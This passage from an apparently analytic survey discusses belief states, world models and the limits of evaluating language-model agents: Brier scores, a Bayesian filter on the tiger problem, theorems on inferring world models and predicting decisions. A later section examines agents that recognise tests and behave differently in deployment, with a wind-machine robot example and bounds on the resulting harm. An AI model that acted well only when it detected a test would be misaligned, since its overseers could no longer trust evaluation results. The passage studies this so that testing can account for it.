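| Average | 65.3 | 74.0 | 79.3 |

The labels seem to matter. The average fell to 65.3 when the belief model could use only "confirmed" and "unknown", and to 45.3 when plain summaries replaced the labelled claims, although that version also left the belief model untrained.

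The accuracy of the labels is less clear. Singh and colleagues turned them into probabilities and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, which is still worse than always answering 50%. Part of the error may come from the conversion, which counts "unknown" as a probability of 0. A true claim labeled "unknown" therefore gets the worst possible score, as if the agent had called it certainly false. A language-model judge, which can be wrong, also decided which claims were true.

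Even with perfect labels, the list would not be a belief state. "The key is in the kitchen" and "the key is in the garden" might each have a probability of 50%, but the labels don't record that one rules out the other. An agent that finds no key in the kitchen can conclude that it is in the garden only if the language model works out again that the key can't be in both places.

Confidence in separate steps has the same weakness, since it can be accurate for each step without giving the probability that the whole task succeeds. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a single coin toss decides whether each of a task's two steps succeeds. A stated confidence of 50% is exactly right for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In their experiments, which covered four models and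 runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

### A Bayesian filter outside the language model

In *Belief-State Engine*, an ordinary program stores a POMDP's transition and observation probabilities, applies Bayes' rule after each observation and gives the language model a table of hidden states with their current probabilities. The language model doesn't receive the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief state always lead to the same distribution over actions. The paper proves that the combined system is a policy for the belief MDP and has the same value as that policy has there, but this doesn't imply that the language model chooses good actions.

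The main test used the two-door tiger problem and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent with the external filter opened the correct door in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that saw only the latest observation succeeded in 32, as did one that kept a belief in ordinary prose. Those two agents always opened a door after a single reading, which is 85% accurate. The agent with the filter listened 1.45 more times on average. This is close to the rule of waiting until the readings for one side outnumber those for the other by two, which would take about 1.7 further readings and be right 97% of the time.

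The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate run with the same settings, the agent with the filter succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. Comparisons with classical POMDP planners and a replication on an open-weight model were planned but not carried out because the budget was too small.

In a larger test, each agent had to attack a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 hidden states. The agent with the prose belief had the highest average return, at 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the agent with the filter and −5.40 for the one with no belief. The confidence intervals overlapped so much that the test doesn't show which agent is best.

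In both problems the experimenters wrote the environment, so the filter had the true probabilities. An agent that manages a company's software would not have them, and just 40 yes-or-no facts about the system would give more than a trillion hidden states. A program can approximate the belief over that many states by tracking a sample of them, but it still needs a model of how each action changes the facts and how likely each observation is. When an observation has probability zero in the model, the engine records it for a human operator, much as a runtime monitor would.

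### Whether better scores show robustness

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's tasks, so it can rise while performance in some environments gets worse. Agent-BRACE, for example, averages 5.3 points higher than the agent without a belief, but its lowest score is 69.0, on Cooking, while the other agent's lowest is 72.5, on Treasure. A worst-case comparison over the three kinds of game would therefore favour the agent without a belief. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 games of each kind, and with that many games the 3.5-point difference between the lowest scores could be due to chance. With the smaller base model, Agent-BRACE had both the higher average and the higher minimum.

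The scores are still some evidence of robustness. Agent-BRACE never trained on Treasure, and it coped with games several times longer than those it trained on. But Treasure, like Quest, involves finding one's way through rooms. Cooking is built differently and requires a series of sub-goals, and Agent-BRACE's advantage disappeared there with the larger model. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Agent-BRACE completed 30.7% and the agent without a belief completed 27.9%. That is an improvement, but an agent that fails more than two-thirds of the tasks is not robust.

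### What competence reveals about an agent's world model

Success at many very different goals would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to achieve without knowing how the environment works. A theorem makes this precise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) first restates the original version, which covers deterministic agents that see the full state of a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must be competent at every goal with up to $n$ stages, meaning that its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

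Suppose a command succeeds with unknown probability $P$. An examiner gives the agent a goal that it meets if it first takes action $a$ and then at most $k$ of its next 20 attempts at the command succeed, or if it first takes action $b$ and then more than $k$ succeed. A competent agent picks $b$ when $k$ is small and $a$ when $k$ is large, and the point where it switches shows roughly how many successes it expects. When $P=0.35$, the expected number is 7. In Cifuentes's worked example, with $\delta=0.2$, the switch can come at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate of $P$ between 0.25 and 0.35.

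In the original theorem, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is about 0.075 for $n=101$ and 0.024 for $n=1{,}001$.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin, and then pursues the matching goal as well as possible, always achieves at least half the best success probability. Because its choices reveal nothing, this method requires the limit on $\delta$.

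Surprisingly, the extension to partial observability has the same error bound, which applies even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent needs its knowledge only for the first action. After that, moving at random is good enough, because there is no time limit and the agent will eventually reach the right state. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

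Users judge a language-model agent mainly by what they can see, such as a passing test or a satisfied reply, so success on those goals does not necessarily show that the agent knows the hidden facts behind them.

The method estimates one transition at a time, so an auditor could in principle check only the dangerous ones, such as the probability that a clean-up command deletes live data. The agent only has to reveal its first action and never has to run the command. Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for deterministic agents. For example, if an agent prefers a goal of one success to a goal of five failures in a row, it must put the probability of success at about 0.245 or higher.

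An auditor can infer $P$ from the agent's choices only if the agent is competent at these unusual goals, as the theorem assumes, but measuring that competence requires already knowing $P$. Good results on ordinary tasks don't establish it. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a very general agent must have learned about its environment than for certifying a particular agent.

### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

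*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what we can infer about an agent's decisions in a different environment if we know that it understands its training environment. The paper favours the observer by assuming that the agent has a causal model of the world, correctly predicts the effect of each decision in training, and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the model.

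Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into two blood-pressure categories, and 40% are in category 1. In that category, A works for everyone and B works for half. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug that puts them all in category 1.

The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond after a drug had changed their blood pressure. A's success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and B's anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data. In one, A works for 80% of the patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict whether it will choose A or B.

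Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change fixes some variable at a known value $z$. When the outcome is simply success or failure and there is no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out B if and only if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(z,\text{success})\;>\;\Pr\nolimits_B(z,\text{success})+1-\Pr\nolimits_B(z).$$

The left side is the lowest possible success rate for A after the change (0.4 in the example), and the right side is the highest possible rate for B (0.8). If the treatments worked equally well in category 1 but more than two-thirds of patients were already in it, the condition would hold and the observer could rule out B. A change is easier to predict when what it makes common was already common in training.

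Observing the agent in several environments or having reliable knowledge of the causal structure tightens the limits, while relaxing the assumptions loosens them. For example, if the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, the difference between the two sides worsens from −0.40 to −0.55.

The most important result for unverified environments is that if the observer and the agent know only that some part of the environment works differently, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The agent may still behave well, but its past behaviour can't show that it will unless someone adds an assumption about the change or observes the agent in the new environment.

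### Agents that can recognise a test

Testing an agent in conditions as close as possible to the new environment works only to the extent that the agent can't tell the two apart. Suppose engineers test the robot with two routes on a fenced track with a wind machine, and its policy is to take the long route whenever it hears the machine and the short route otherwise. On the track it earns 4 in every test. Outdoors, where there is no machine, it always takes the short route and earns −40 in wind. Training that penalised the short route only on the track could produce this policy without the robot intending to deceive anyone.

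The earlier bound for a change of distribution also limits how much difference such cues can make. Suppose a language-model agent reads some text and then makes one critical decision, and let $d$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of that text in tests and in deployment. The rate of harmful decisions is then at most $d$ higher in deployment than in tests.

The distance $d$ also determines how easy it is to recognise a test. If tests and real cases are equally common, the best possible detector is right with probability $(1+d)/2$.

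| Accuracy of the best detector | $d$ | Possible rate of harmful decisions in deployment after none in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 90% |

These are the worst possible rates, but an agent that ignores the cues would do just as well in deployment as in tests. Engineers can train a detector to estimate the accuracy in the first column, but the detector's accuracy is only a lower bound, because the agent may use a cue that the detector misses. Test results therefore carry over reliably only to environments that the agent can't distinguish from the test.

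This also makes improved test results hard to interpret. Suppose a new version of an agent makes fewer harmful decisions in tests than the old one, but remarks more often that it seems to be in a test. It may behave better, recognise tests better, or both, and the rate of harmful decisions alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI and the doubts about it

A proof could avoid this problem, because it covers a policy's response to every observation that the model allows, whether or not the observation looks like a test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems around such proofs. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification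 in the world model. Bellot and colleagues see their own results as support for designing and inferring world models, since behaviour alone leaves so much undetermined.

The proof would still hold only relative to the world model, so the main doubt is whether anyone can build a good enough one for an open environment. Krentsel and colleagues' argument about the model gap applies here, and even Delgrange, who favours verified world models, shares the doubt. Lin and colleagues raise a separate problem with the specification. A rule against deleting a file is easy to express in terms of the system's state, but there is generally no such rule for "the agent's reasoning is correct", so an agent can give a confidently wrong answer without breaking any formal rule.

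A defender can reply that a world model can leave uncertain parts open, as in infra-Bayesianism, and assume only that a user's reply could be anything. A fairly simple model may be enough to prove that a program in a sandbox without network access can't send an email, provided the sandbox works as described. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest using shields for irreversible tool calls and permission limits, where designers can specify the unsafe actions in advance, and estimating the agent's reliability for everything else.

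Verifying actions against a model works less well when the agent's job is to influence the part that the model leaves open. If the model allows the reader of an email to do anything in response, no verifier can prove that sending it will have acceptable results. Either the verifier would have to block every email, or the specification would have to ignore what readers do. A more detailed model of readers would let the verifier approve more emails, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

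Recent theory doesn't yet remove this difficulty. Cifuentes's theorem could help recover a model from a competent agent, but it assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities. The Belief-State Engine could use a model learned from data, but its soundness in the real environment would then be limited by that model's accuracy.
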